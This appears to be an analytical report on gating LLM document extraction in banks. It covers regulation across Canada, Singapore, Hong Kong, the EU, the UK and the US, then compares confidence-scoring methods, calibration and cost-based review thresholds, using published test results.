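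Under E-23, a model's risk rating determines how closely the bank must review and monitor it and who may approve it. Autonomy is one factor in the rating, so a bank that removes human review from a pipeline may have to raise the rating. The rating is also meant to reflect the risk before controls, so a bank can't give an LLM a low rating simply because the gate catches most of its errors. For autonomous or hard-to-inspect models, OSFI asks model owners to consider alternative controls. Human review could be one, but the guideline doesn't make it compulsory for any class of output. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline doesn't prohibit any particular modelling approach.

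Firms asked OSFI for a grace period to validate updates to third-party models after deployment. OSFI declined, although a bank may adopt an exceptions policy for limited uses before validation is complete. A review of a third-party model should also include the models that feed it. If a bank buys an extraction product built on another company's LLM, its review should cover that LLM too.

### AI guidance in Singapore and Hong Kong

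The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*), including generative AI and AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 7, 2028. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a bank follows them can affect how MAS views its risk.

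Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists clear accountability, life-cycle controls and management of third-party AI among the main expectations, and notes that firms may tailor their approach to their own risks. The November 2025 consultation draft gave more detail on human review. According to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a bank's risk assessment would cover how autonomous the AI is and how much people oversee it. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that human oversight would also have to allow for decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under such a standard, a bank could not count human review as a safeguard just because a reviewer had approved the output.

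Singapore's banks can also draw on a handbook that the Association of Banks in Singapore published in March 2026, which includes a case study of document extraction, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Tan adds that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) comes closest to requiring a person for particular outputs. Its *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a circular to all banks, sets principles for customer-facing uses and builds on 2019 principles for AI and big data. Those earlier principles are annexed to the circular and listed as current in the HKMA's register. A summary generated by the law firm Timothy Loh LLP's own AI system lists human-in-the-loop oversight in the early stages of customer-facing use and a way for customers to opt out. Fintech News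 Hong Kong's *HKMA Stresses Accountability, ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ in Generative AI Banking* (2024) also mentions the human-in-the-loop requirement in its headline.

The circular would clearly cover a chatbot that tells an applicant whether her documents are sufficient. It is less clear whether it covers an LLM that reads payslips in the back office, where the customer never sees the output. The case for covering the LLM is stronger if a refusal follows automatically, because the customer then receives the result of the reading. Banks can test generative AI in a risk-controlled environment that the HKMA runs with the technology hub Cyberport. HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025) announced a report that shares practical lessons but does not set rules.

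### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets a firmer limit. Article 22 gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the applicant doesn't invoke it.

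A bank may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on contract or consent, the bank must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An EU lender may therefore be able to refuse loans automatically if it has one of these legal grounds and staff who can reconsider the refusals.

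Contractual necessity is the most disputed ground for automating a decision. A lender could argue that it can't process thousands of small online applications in minutes without automation. An applicant could reply that a person could review only the refusals, since approvals rarely prompt complaints. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would favour the lender.

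A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person reviews it. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome and to consider all the relevant data. An employee who spends 12 seconds confirming each refusal could hardly meet that standard.

Payslips can also contain data that gets special protection under the GDPR. A deduction for union dues reveals trade union membership, and a German payslip can reveal religion through church tax. Automated decisions that use such data need explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. A bank can avoid much of the problem by not extracting those fields, or by keeping them out of the credit model even when the LLM's confidence score is high.

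### SCHUFA, and when a score is the decision

On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 on whether a score can itself be the automated decision. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

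The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when granting, refusing or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as the decision, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty under Article 22 to do so.

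The judgment concerned a credit score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. A confidence score concerns only how a document was read, not the applicant. It would be a stretch to call reading a payslip an automated decision just because the gate used a confidence score. An extracted salary is also a fact about the person, not a prediction of her behaviour. The lender that extracted it can itself explain a refusal, so the gap that worried the court is much smaller.

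But the court's reasoning matters for a pipeline, because the court looked at what determined the outcome in practice, not at who formally took the last step. In the payslip example, the refusal is a decision based solely on automated processing, and the LLM's reading is part of that processing. The refusal might still count as solely automated if an underwriter signed it after seeing only a recommendation that the bank's system had derived from the reading. An underwriter who opens the payslip, notices the €3,400 and can approve the loan would be making a human decision, even though an LLM prepared the file.

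A later judgment, in case C-203/22 of February 27, 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. For the misread payslip, a useful explanation would include the income figure the bank used, because the applicant could immediately spot the error.

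EU consumer credit law goes further than Article 22 in one respect. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing isn't the sole basis of the decision. A lender therefore can't refuse a request for review on the grounds that an employee took part.

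### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision based on ordinary personal data. The stricter rules still apply to special categories of data, such as health, religion and union membership.

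The lender must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, the lender must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

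A British lender may therefore let its system refuse the applicant with the misread payslip, as long as it offers these safeguards. If she objects, a person has to reconsider the case. In the EU, the same lender would first have to show that an exception applied. The British lender may therefore automate more, even if its gate performs no better.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk AI systems used to assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. The bank that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system.

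The AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each credit score, so human-on-the-loop oversight can be enough. But the GDPR still applies, so a bank whose trained supervisors meet the AI Act's standard could still breach Article 22 if none of them took part in a refusal and no exception applied.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2, 2028.

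An LLM that only reads payslips may fall outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment, provided they pose no significant risk. Its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes payslip extraction. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. If the bank asks the same LLM to judge whether an applicant's income is stable enough for the loan, the LLM is probably profiling her. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

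The exemption depends on whether the system materially influences the outcome, as well as on whether its task is narrow. A lender might argue that extraction is always a narrow task, even when it leads to a refusal. That argument is weaker in the payslip example, where the extracted figure determined the outcome, than for a system whose output an underwriter compares with the page. Splitting the pipeline into separately named products would not change its influence on the outcome.

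### US duties to give reasons and investigate disputes

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. A bank may refuse a loan automatically, but it must be able to explain the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. Citing the bank's internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

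The stated reasons for refusing a loan must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a value failed the gate because the LLM couldn't read a blurred payslip, and the system refused the loan for that reason, the true reason would be that the bank could not verify the income, not that the income was insufficient. The bank would do better to ask for a clearer copy or send the page to a reviewer, since the applicant may earn enough.

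A confident misreading is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, "income insufficient for the amount requested" describes the factor the bank considered, because its system used an income of €2,400. The notice might satisfy Regulation B even though that figure is wrong. The applicant, who earns €3,400, may conclude that the bank wants a higher income. If the notice gave the figure, she could correct the mistake at once. Regulation B doesn't generally require the figure, but including it would take the bank little effort.

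The duty to investigate comes mainly from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a consumer disputes an item on a credit report, the credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must pass the dispute to the bank that supplied the item. The bank must then investigate, review the information the bureau sent and correct any errors it finds. Consumers can also take many disputes directly to the bank. These rights cover information that banks report to bureaus, such as balances and missed payments, but don't by themselves give an applicant a right to dispute a payslip figure that a lender used internally.

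In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that a reasonable investigation of a disputed debt requires more than a superficial check. The bank MBNA had reported that Linda Johnson owed a credit card debt, but she maintained that she was only an authorised user of her former husband's account. MBNA's staff compared the dispute with the bank's own computer records, found that they matched and confirmed the debt without looking for the original application. A jury awarded Johnson $90,300, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

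The same problem arises if an LLM extracted the disputed fact. Suppose the LLM misread a loan agreement and recorded a guarantor as a co-borrower. If the bank checks the dispute against its database, it will find the same error and treat it as confirmation. The bank has to check the agreement itself, so it needs to keep the page image and a link from each value to its place on the page. The original confidence score is weak evidence here because it does not take the consumer's objection into account.

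The Act doesn't require the investigator to be human. A new automated reading might reasonably settle a dispute over a clearly printed balance, but it would be much riskier where the consumer disputes what a document means or whether a signature is authentic. Since a dispute is already a sign that something may be wrong, a bank has good reason to let the pipeline gather the documents and have a person decide.

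These requirements did not change in substance in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May, but withdrawing guidance does not change duties set by statutes and regulations. In November, it proposed amending Regulation B on discrimination claims based on statistical effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, but it did not propose removing the duty to give specific reasons.

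### Five bank tasks

The table applies these rules to five tasks. "May decide" means no rule discussed here requires a person to approve each output, provided the gate meets the bank's error budget. The entries for payslips and US disputes are partly judgement, because the law doesn't address LLM extraction directly.

| Task | What the gate may do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Put a contract date into an internal search index | May decide | Model risk rules such as SS1/23 and E-23, in proportion to the risk |
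| Read income from a payslip for an EU consumer loan | May only prepare, if the figure could lead to a refusal | GDPR Article 22 for the refusal; AI Act exemption for preparatory tasks |
| Refuse a consumer loan | EU: must send to a person unless an exception applies. UK: may decide, with safeguards and stricter limits for special categories. US: may decide, with specific reasons | GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA; UK Articles 22A to 22D; US Regulation B |
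| Reconsider an automated refusal when an EU or UK applicant asks for human intervention | Must always send to a person | GDPR Article 22 and the Consumer Credit Directive; UK Article 22C |
| Resolve a US consumer's dispute about a debt the bank reported | May only prepare, as the safer course | Fair Credit Reporting Act and *Johnson v. MBNA* |

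## Which confidence scores can tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Where the law lets a gate accept outputs without review, the gate works only if its confidence score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. In published tests, separate models trained on labelled examples gave the best scores, especially when they also checked a value against the page. An LLM's rating of its own answer is much easier to get but usually works much worse, although some recent LLMs rate their answers fairly well.

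### Six ways to score an output

| Score | How it works | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | Software averages the probabilities the LLM computed while writing the answer | Token probabilities from the provider |
| Stated confidence | The LLM writes a number next to its answer | Text output |
| Agreement across samples | The LLM answers the same request several times, and the score is the share of answers that match | Text output, one call per sample |
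| Second model as judge | Another LLM call grades the answer | Text output, at least one more call |
| Probe on hidden states | A small classifier reads the LLM's internal calculations | The LLM's weights, labelled examples |
| Text-only classifier | A separate classifier reads the document, the question and the answer | Text output, labelled examples |

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. To get a score, software averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the N tokens of the answer and converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1:

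score = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N]

Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but it can also hide a doubtful digit. Suppose an account number has 12 tokens. Eleven have a probability of 0.99, and one, a smudged digit, has 0.60. The account number scores 0.95, while a three-token amount with the same doubtful digit would score 0.84. The lowest token probability is 0.60 in both cases, so it is useful alongside the average. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) uses both.

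The choice of tokens to average also matters. In tests by Alves and Vermeersch, this score had an AUROC of 0.80 when they averaged over the answer alone. It fell to 0.64 when they averaged over everything the LLM wrote, because four-fifths of that was formatting and explanation.

Many banks can't compute this score because their LLM provider doesn't return token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, report that Anthropic's models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not return them at the time of their tests.

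Stated confidence and judging need only text. A judge can be a different LLM or a second call to the same one. A single call that grades every field on a form costs less than one call per field but misses more errors. However, one company told Goh and Mueller that making separate calls ran into its provider's usage limits on financial documents with more than 50 fields. Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, makes five calls in parallel with different instructions and averages the results. For whole documents, it also uses the harmonic mean of the field scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. If nine fields score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.90 but the harmonic mean is 0.34. CONSTRUCT found errors better than simpler judges did on four datasets, though both researchers work for Cleanlab, which developed it.

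A probe works from the LLM's hidden states, the lists of numbers the LLM computes for each token. Alves and Vermeersch's probe takes the 2,304 numbers for the last token, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. Training it took less than two minutes and did not change the LLM, but it required about 88,000 graded answers. A probe also needs access to the hidden states, which normally means the bank must run an open model itself. If the bank has graded answers but no such access, it can train a text-only classifier, which uses a separate language model to convert the source text, question and answer into numbers and learns which combinations tend to go with errors.

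### A test on 10,705 answers

Alves and Vermeersch tested five of the six methods on one LLM, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and left out repeated sampling because of its cost. The same LLM acted as the judge in a separate call. They also tested Laya, a purpose-built judging model that returns a probability without writing any text. Of the 10,705 test answers, 81% were correct. The table shows how many answers a pipeline could accept using each score within each of three error budgets.

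| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 10% budget | At 5% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLM as its own judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

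At the 5% budget, the probe accepted 62.1% of the answers, nearly three times as many as the next best score. The wrong answers it accepted made up about 3% of all answers. In the review queue, 43% of answers were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

AUROC alone would not have predicted these differences. Laya's AUROC of 0.74 is not far below the 0.80 of token log-probability. Yet Laya accepted more than half of the answers at a 10% error budget and almost none at 5%. AUROC measures ranking across all pairs of right and wrong answers, whereas a strict threshold depends only on the answers with the highest scores. If wrong answers are mixed in among those, the threshold has to rise until hardly any answers pass. A bank choosing between scores should therefore compare coverage at its own error budget.

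The ranking of methods is more useful to a bank than the exact percentages. The LLM tested has two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its failure to rate its own answers doesn't show that a larger LLM would fail too. The researchers work for a consultancy that sells AI services, but their results don't favor the easiest products to sell, which simply ask an LLM how confident it is.

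### Why stated confidence looked well calibrated

The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, helps explain how stated confidence could be among the best-calibrated scores in this test and still accept nothing. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If one groups answers with similar scores, the Brier score splits into three parts:

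Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's mean score and its accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better, because it measures miscalibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when the score separates mostly correct answers from mostly wrong ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so it depends on the LLM and not on the score.

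| Score | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 |
| LLM as its own judge | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Stated confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| The overall accuracy, given to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Stated confidence had a reliability error of only 0.006 because the LLM gave most answers about the same confidence, which was close to its overall accuracy. Score A in the loan example, which gives every field 0.95, is well calibrated for the same reason. Stated confidence varied little with correctness, as its resolution of 0.012 shows.

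The LLM also gave only eight different confidence values across all 10,705 answers, so the gate had only a few possible thresholds. None of them worked, because even the answers with the highest stated confidence were less than 90% correct.

The probe's Brier score was no better than a constant's, because its poor calibration cancelled out its high resolution. A bank choosing by Brier score would have preferred stated confidence to the probe. It would also choose wrongly in the loan example, where Score A's Brier score is 0.048 and Score B's is 0.190, but only Score B works as a gate. Perfect calibration would lower Score B's Brier score only to 0.044, barely better than Score A's, even though its gate cuts the accepted error rate from 5% to 0.5%. When errors are rare, an improvement that matters a great deal to the bank barely changes the Brier score.

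### What Platt scaling can and can't repair

Platt scaling is a standard way to correct miscalibration. It converts each score p into log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), then multiplies by a number a, adds a number b and converts the result back into a probability. The bank chooses a and b to fit a set of labelled outputs. With a = 1 and b = 1, for example, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.92. This correction would suit scores that are consistently too low, as the probe's were.

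Platt scaling cut the probe's average gap between score and accuracy from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of any method. Stated confidence also became better calibrated, but its Brier score stayed at 0.15 because it did so little to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

Platt scaling can't fix a poor ranking, because it preserves the order of the scores as long as a is positive. In the example, a threshold of 0.92 on the new scores accepts the same outputs as a threshold of 0.80 on the old ones.

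A single correction for all fields can also hide differences between them. Kumar found that scores for numbers were well calibrated, but high scores for free text overstated its accuracy. One curve fitted to both would tend to make scores too low for numbers and leave them too high for text. Separate curves for amounts and addresses would avoid this if the bank has enough labelled examples of each.

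### Errors that every sample repeats

Repeated sampling detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If an LLM reads a smudged 3 as a 2 on two attempts out of five, the disagreement lowers the score. But if an unusual label leads it to mistake net pay for gross pay, it may do so all five times, and the wrong figure would then get a perfect score. If 70 of 100 errors repeat on every attempt, sampling can catch at most the other 30, however many samples the bank takes.

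Jin and colleagues had two vision-language models read each document five times and tested agreement between the readings as a confidence score. Its AUROC for telling correct fields from incorrect ones was only 0.54 to 0.73. At a 10% error budget, it could be used to accept no more than 0.4% of fields. They attribute this to the many extraction errors that recur in every reading.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem on hard science questions. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered each question 50 times. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the questions. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, compared with 52% of all questions, so an answer with strong agreement was only slightly more likely to be right. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate.

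A second model can catch some of these errors because it may not make them itself, but different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. Two models reading a document would rarely invent the same wrong value, but they could easily pick the same wrong one from the page, such as the print date instead of the issue date. Agreement between two models should therefore raise the confidence score, but it doesn't prove that the output is right.

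### Inside the OCBC gate

The OCBC system first looks for a value among the words that optical character recognition found. If the value isn't on the page, it is probably wrong. If it appears in several places, the system has to account for the LLM possibly having taken it from the wrong one. The system then gathers evidence about the value by calculating 34 measurements in three groups.

The 11 perception measurements concern whether the value is legible. They include the sharpness and contrast of the image, the height of the print, and the share of characters that are easy to confuse, such as 0 and O or 5 and S. The system also measures how far the vision-language model's value differs from the text that character recognition found in the same spot. The model's stated confidence is also one of the measurements.

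The 15 layout measurements help show whether the value is where it should be. The system measures the value's position relative to the nearest label, usually the word to its left or above it, and divides by the label's height so that scan size doesn't matter. It then lays a 32-by-32 grid over the page, marks the squares that contain text and finds the 50 past documents with the most similar pattern. The field's position on those documents shows where to expect it on this one. If there are no similar documents, the system uses the field's usual position across the collection.

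The eight validation measurements concern the content. Besides the sums and the comparison with a second model, they cover whether dates and currency codes are valid and whether the check digits are correct in identifiers that have them, such as international bank account numbers.

LightGBM, a machine learning program, combines the 34 measurements into one probability. It builds 200 small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It can learn, for instance, that a disagreement between the two models matters more when the template is unfamiliar. Jin and colleagues set the threshold using Learn-Then-Test, a statistical procedure for keeping the error rate among accepted outputs within a set limit.

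One case shows why a value's position on the page matters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the issue date of a broadcast confirmation as 08/06/2020, with a stated confidence of 0.995. That date appeared clearly in the footer, but it was the date someone had printed the form. The other model, Qwen3.6-27B, returned the correct issue date, 07/21/2020. Because an issue date is unlikely to appear in the footer, the combined score was 0.083 for Gemini's answer and 0.943 for Qwen's. The system keeps the higher-scoring value when the models disagree, so it corrected the error without a reviewer.

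Jin and colleagues also calculated how much each group of measurements influenced the scores. Layout accounted for 49%, perception for 39% and validation for 12%. Agreement between the models was one of the most influential single measurements, while the content rules added little. Most of the wrong values were in a valid format, and the test documents had no identifiers with check digits. The rules might matter more on payment instructions, which contain such identifiers.

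### How good are the OCBC results?

The models' own signals (stated confidence and agreement across samples) had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on all three document collections. Coverage in the table is for the full system with both models.

| | Real invoices (DocILE) | Synthetic invoices (FATURA) | Advertising order forms (VRDU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields extracted correctly | 52–54% | 60–64% | 63–64% |
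| AUROC, models' own signals | 0.660–0.736 | 0.544–0.614 | 0.550–0.629 |
| AUROC, combined score | 0.908–0.915 | 0.990–0.997 | 0.921–0.934 |
| Coverage at 10% error budget | 49.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Coverage at 5% error budget | 28.1% | 68.4% | 41.3% |

Using stated confidence alone, a pipeline could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields at the 10% budget, so the improvement is large. It held for both models and all three collections, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

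The coverage figures look low partly because the models extracted many fields wrongly. A gate can't accept more correct fields than the LLM produced, so coverage can't exceed the LLM's accuracy divided by (1 − error budget). With Gemini alone on the synthetic invoices, 63.9% of fields were correct, which limits coverage to 71.0% for a 10% budget. The gate accepted 70.5%, so a better score could have raised coverage by only about 0.5 percentage points. On the real invoices the limit was 59.8% and the gate accepted 42.6%, so both better scoring and better extraction could raise coverage.

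An accuracy of 52% to 64% is poor for 2026, but the models are only part of the reason. The grading was strict. One vendor name, for example, was marked wrong because the model had added the radio station's call sign. The reference answers may also contain mistakes, since Goh and Mueller found major errors in every public dataset of this type that they studied. On four datasets with corrected or newly written answers, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got 77% to 98% of fields right, although they worked from text, not scans.

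The gate's performance with a more accurate LLM is hard to predict. An LLM that gets 95% of fields right meets a 5% error budget without a gate, so the bank would want the gate for a much stricter budget. The remaining errors might be subtler than a date taken from the footer, and the high AUROC on these collections doesn't show that the score could detect them.

A 10% budget is also very loose for payments. If the gate accepted 49.4% of 10,000 fields, up to 494 of the accepted values could be wrong, compared with 30 in the loan example. Even a 5% budget, the strictest that Jin and colleagues report, would allow 140 errors among the 2,810 fields accepted on real invoices. On the advertising forms, tightening the budget cut coverage from 70.8% to 41.3%. Coverage would probably be far lower at a budget of 0.5% or 0.1%.

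Another limitation is that none of the three public collections contains payslips, loan agreements or customers' bank statements. The reported coverage also pools all types of field, so it doesn't show whether amounts are safer than addresses. Jin and colleagues argue that banks mostly see the same templates repeatedly, which suits the layout check, and that banks have plenty of approved documents to learn from. Both points are plausible, but Jin and colleagues give no results from live processing at OCBC. They make a good case for the gate's design, but a bank would still need its own evidence before using it on payments.

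### Two other document gates

Kumar, of the software company Perfios, tested a similar idea with GPT-4o on the DocILE invoices. He prompted the model to read each document twice, first to extract particular fields and then to list whatever it found. The first prompt can lead the model to invent a value for a field that isn't there. The second makes invention less likely, but the model can miss fields that don't stand out. A classifier then combines agreement between the two readings with token probabilities, image quality, position and character recognition results.

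| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier on detailed token statistics | 0.880 |
| Classifier on character recognition | 0.896 |
| Classifier on all the evidence | 0.928 |

As with OCBC, the LLM's own signals were weak and evidence from the page was stronger. The classifier on token statistics did much better than the plain average, which suggests that averaging loses a lot of useful information. However, the test set had only 267 fields, too few to be sure about small differences such as the one between 0.880 and 0.896.

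Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, which is impossible. About 196 of the 267 fields were correct, and a gate with 80% coverage accepts about 214. Even a perfect confidence score would therefore let through at least 18 errors, and accuracy could be no more than 92%. The 99.1% may apply only to a smaller group of the highest-scoring fields. A bank shouldn't use that figure to estimate how much review it could save, but the AUROC results don't depend on it.

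*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use hidden states even when the bank can't see inside its LLM. A closed model, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, extracts values from a page. A small open model then receives the page and the values and marks where each value appears. As it does this, a classifier uses its hidden states to estimate the probability that each value is correct and the probability that the marked location is correct. The location shows a reviewer or auditor where to check the value.

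With Gemini 3 Flash as the extractor, the small model's output probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.730 for values. Adding its hidden states and a measure of what the image showed at the marked spot raised this to 0.914. Training the small model to find locations and adding checks from character recognition raised it further, to 0.940. At a threshold of 0.90, the gate accepted 45% of fields, and 94.5% of those were correct. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which extracted fewer fields correctly, the gate accepted 35%, and 90.4% of those were correct. These results are for familiar kinds of documents, and the scores were much less reliable on unfamiliar forms.

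A simpler version matched values to words on the page without using the small model. At the same threshold, it accepted 13% of fields, and 92.4% of those were correct. Using the hidden states therefore increased coverage a good deal, but it required running a second model on every document.

### Do stronger models know when they are wrong?

Stated confidence varies so much between models that a bank can't assume results for one will apply to another. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst (0.367). Flash-Lite is one of the two models in the OCBC study, so the choice of model may explain part of that study's gap between stated confidence and the combined score. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and a high price doesn't guarantee good calibration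 either.

In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the stated confidence of several cheaper commercial models also did poorly at separating right from wrong answers to mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.557 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A method that learned from both hidden states and written reasoning reached 0.878.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On six tests of reasoning, coding and questions about images, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.90 and differed from its actual accuracy by no more than 0.08 on average. On all six tests, stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement across ten samples did, at about a tenth of the cost. For a bank with a model of this quality, stated confidence is a reasonable input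 to a combined score.

Stated confidence is still a weak basis for a strict gate. On the four reasoning tests, 90% of the answers in the top tenth by stated confidence were correct. If a bank's documents gave similar results, even a gate that accepted only that top tenth would exceed a 5% error budget. But none of these tests used bank documents, and reading a clearly printed amount is much easier than solving an olympiad problem.

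Zhang and colleagues got better results by using the model's track record to adjust its stated confidence. For each new task, their system finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. The system then shows the model part of this record, asks for a revised confidence and averages that with the past accuracy. Of the tenth of answers with the highest scores, 98% were correct. The method needs neither token probabilities nor hidden states, so it works with a vendor's LLM.

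Banks already collect much of the necessary record, because reviewers correct wrong values every day. But the outcomes have to come from an independent check. When Zhang and colleagues let the model grade its own past answers, the scores were worse than with no outcomes, because the model tended to mark its most confident errors as correct. A record built only from the review queue would miss every error the gate had accepted, so the bank would also need to check a sample of accepted outputs.

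## How is the threshold chosen?

A bank can calculate the threshold for a confidence gate by comparing the cost of having a person review an output with the cost of letting a wrong output through. The more an error costs relative to a review, the higher the threshold should be. Most banks also have an error budget and a limited number of reviewers, and either constraint can lead them to choose a different threshold from the one based on costs alone.

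### The cost rule

The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated the choice between naming a character and rejecting it as a problem of minimising expected loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections.

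Suppose a review costs c, an undetected error costs L, and an output has probability p of being correct. Accepting the output costs (1 − p)L on average. Reviewing it costs c, if the reviewer always finds the error. Accepting is therefore at least as cheap when (1 − p)L ≤ c, which gives the rule:

accept if p ≥ 1 − c/L

If a review costs c = $0.50 and an error costs L = $50, the threshold is 0.99. Of 100 outputs that are each 99% likely to be correct, one is wrong on average, so accepting them all costs $50, the same as reviewing them all. If an error in an account number costs $5,000, the threshold for account numbers is 0.9999. At that confidence, the bank would pay for 10,000 reviews to catch one error on average.

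Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share r, the expected cost of a review becomes c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L, and the rule becomes:

accept if p ≥ 1 − c/(rL)

If reviewers catch only 80% of errors (r = 0.8), the $50 threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.9875. Each review is worth less, so the bank can justify fewer of them. Its total losses still rise, so it may do better to improve the reviewing than to lower the threshold.

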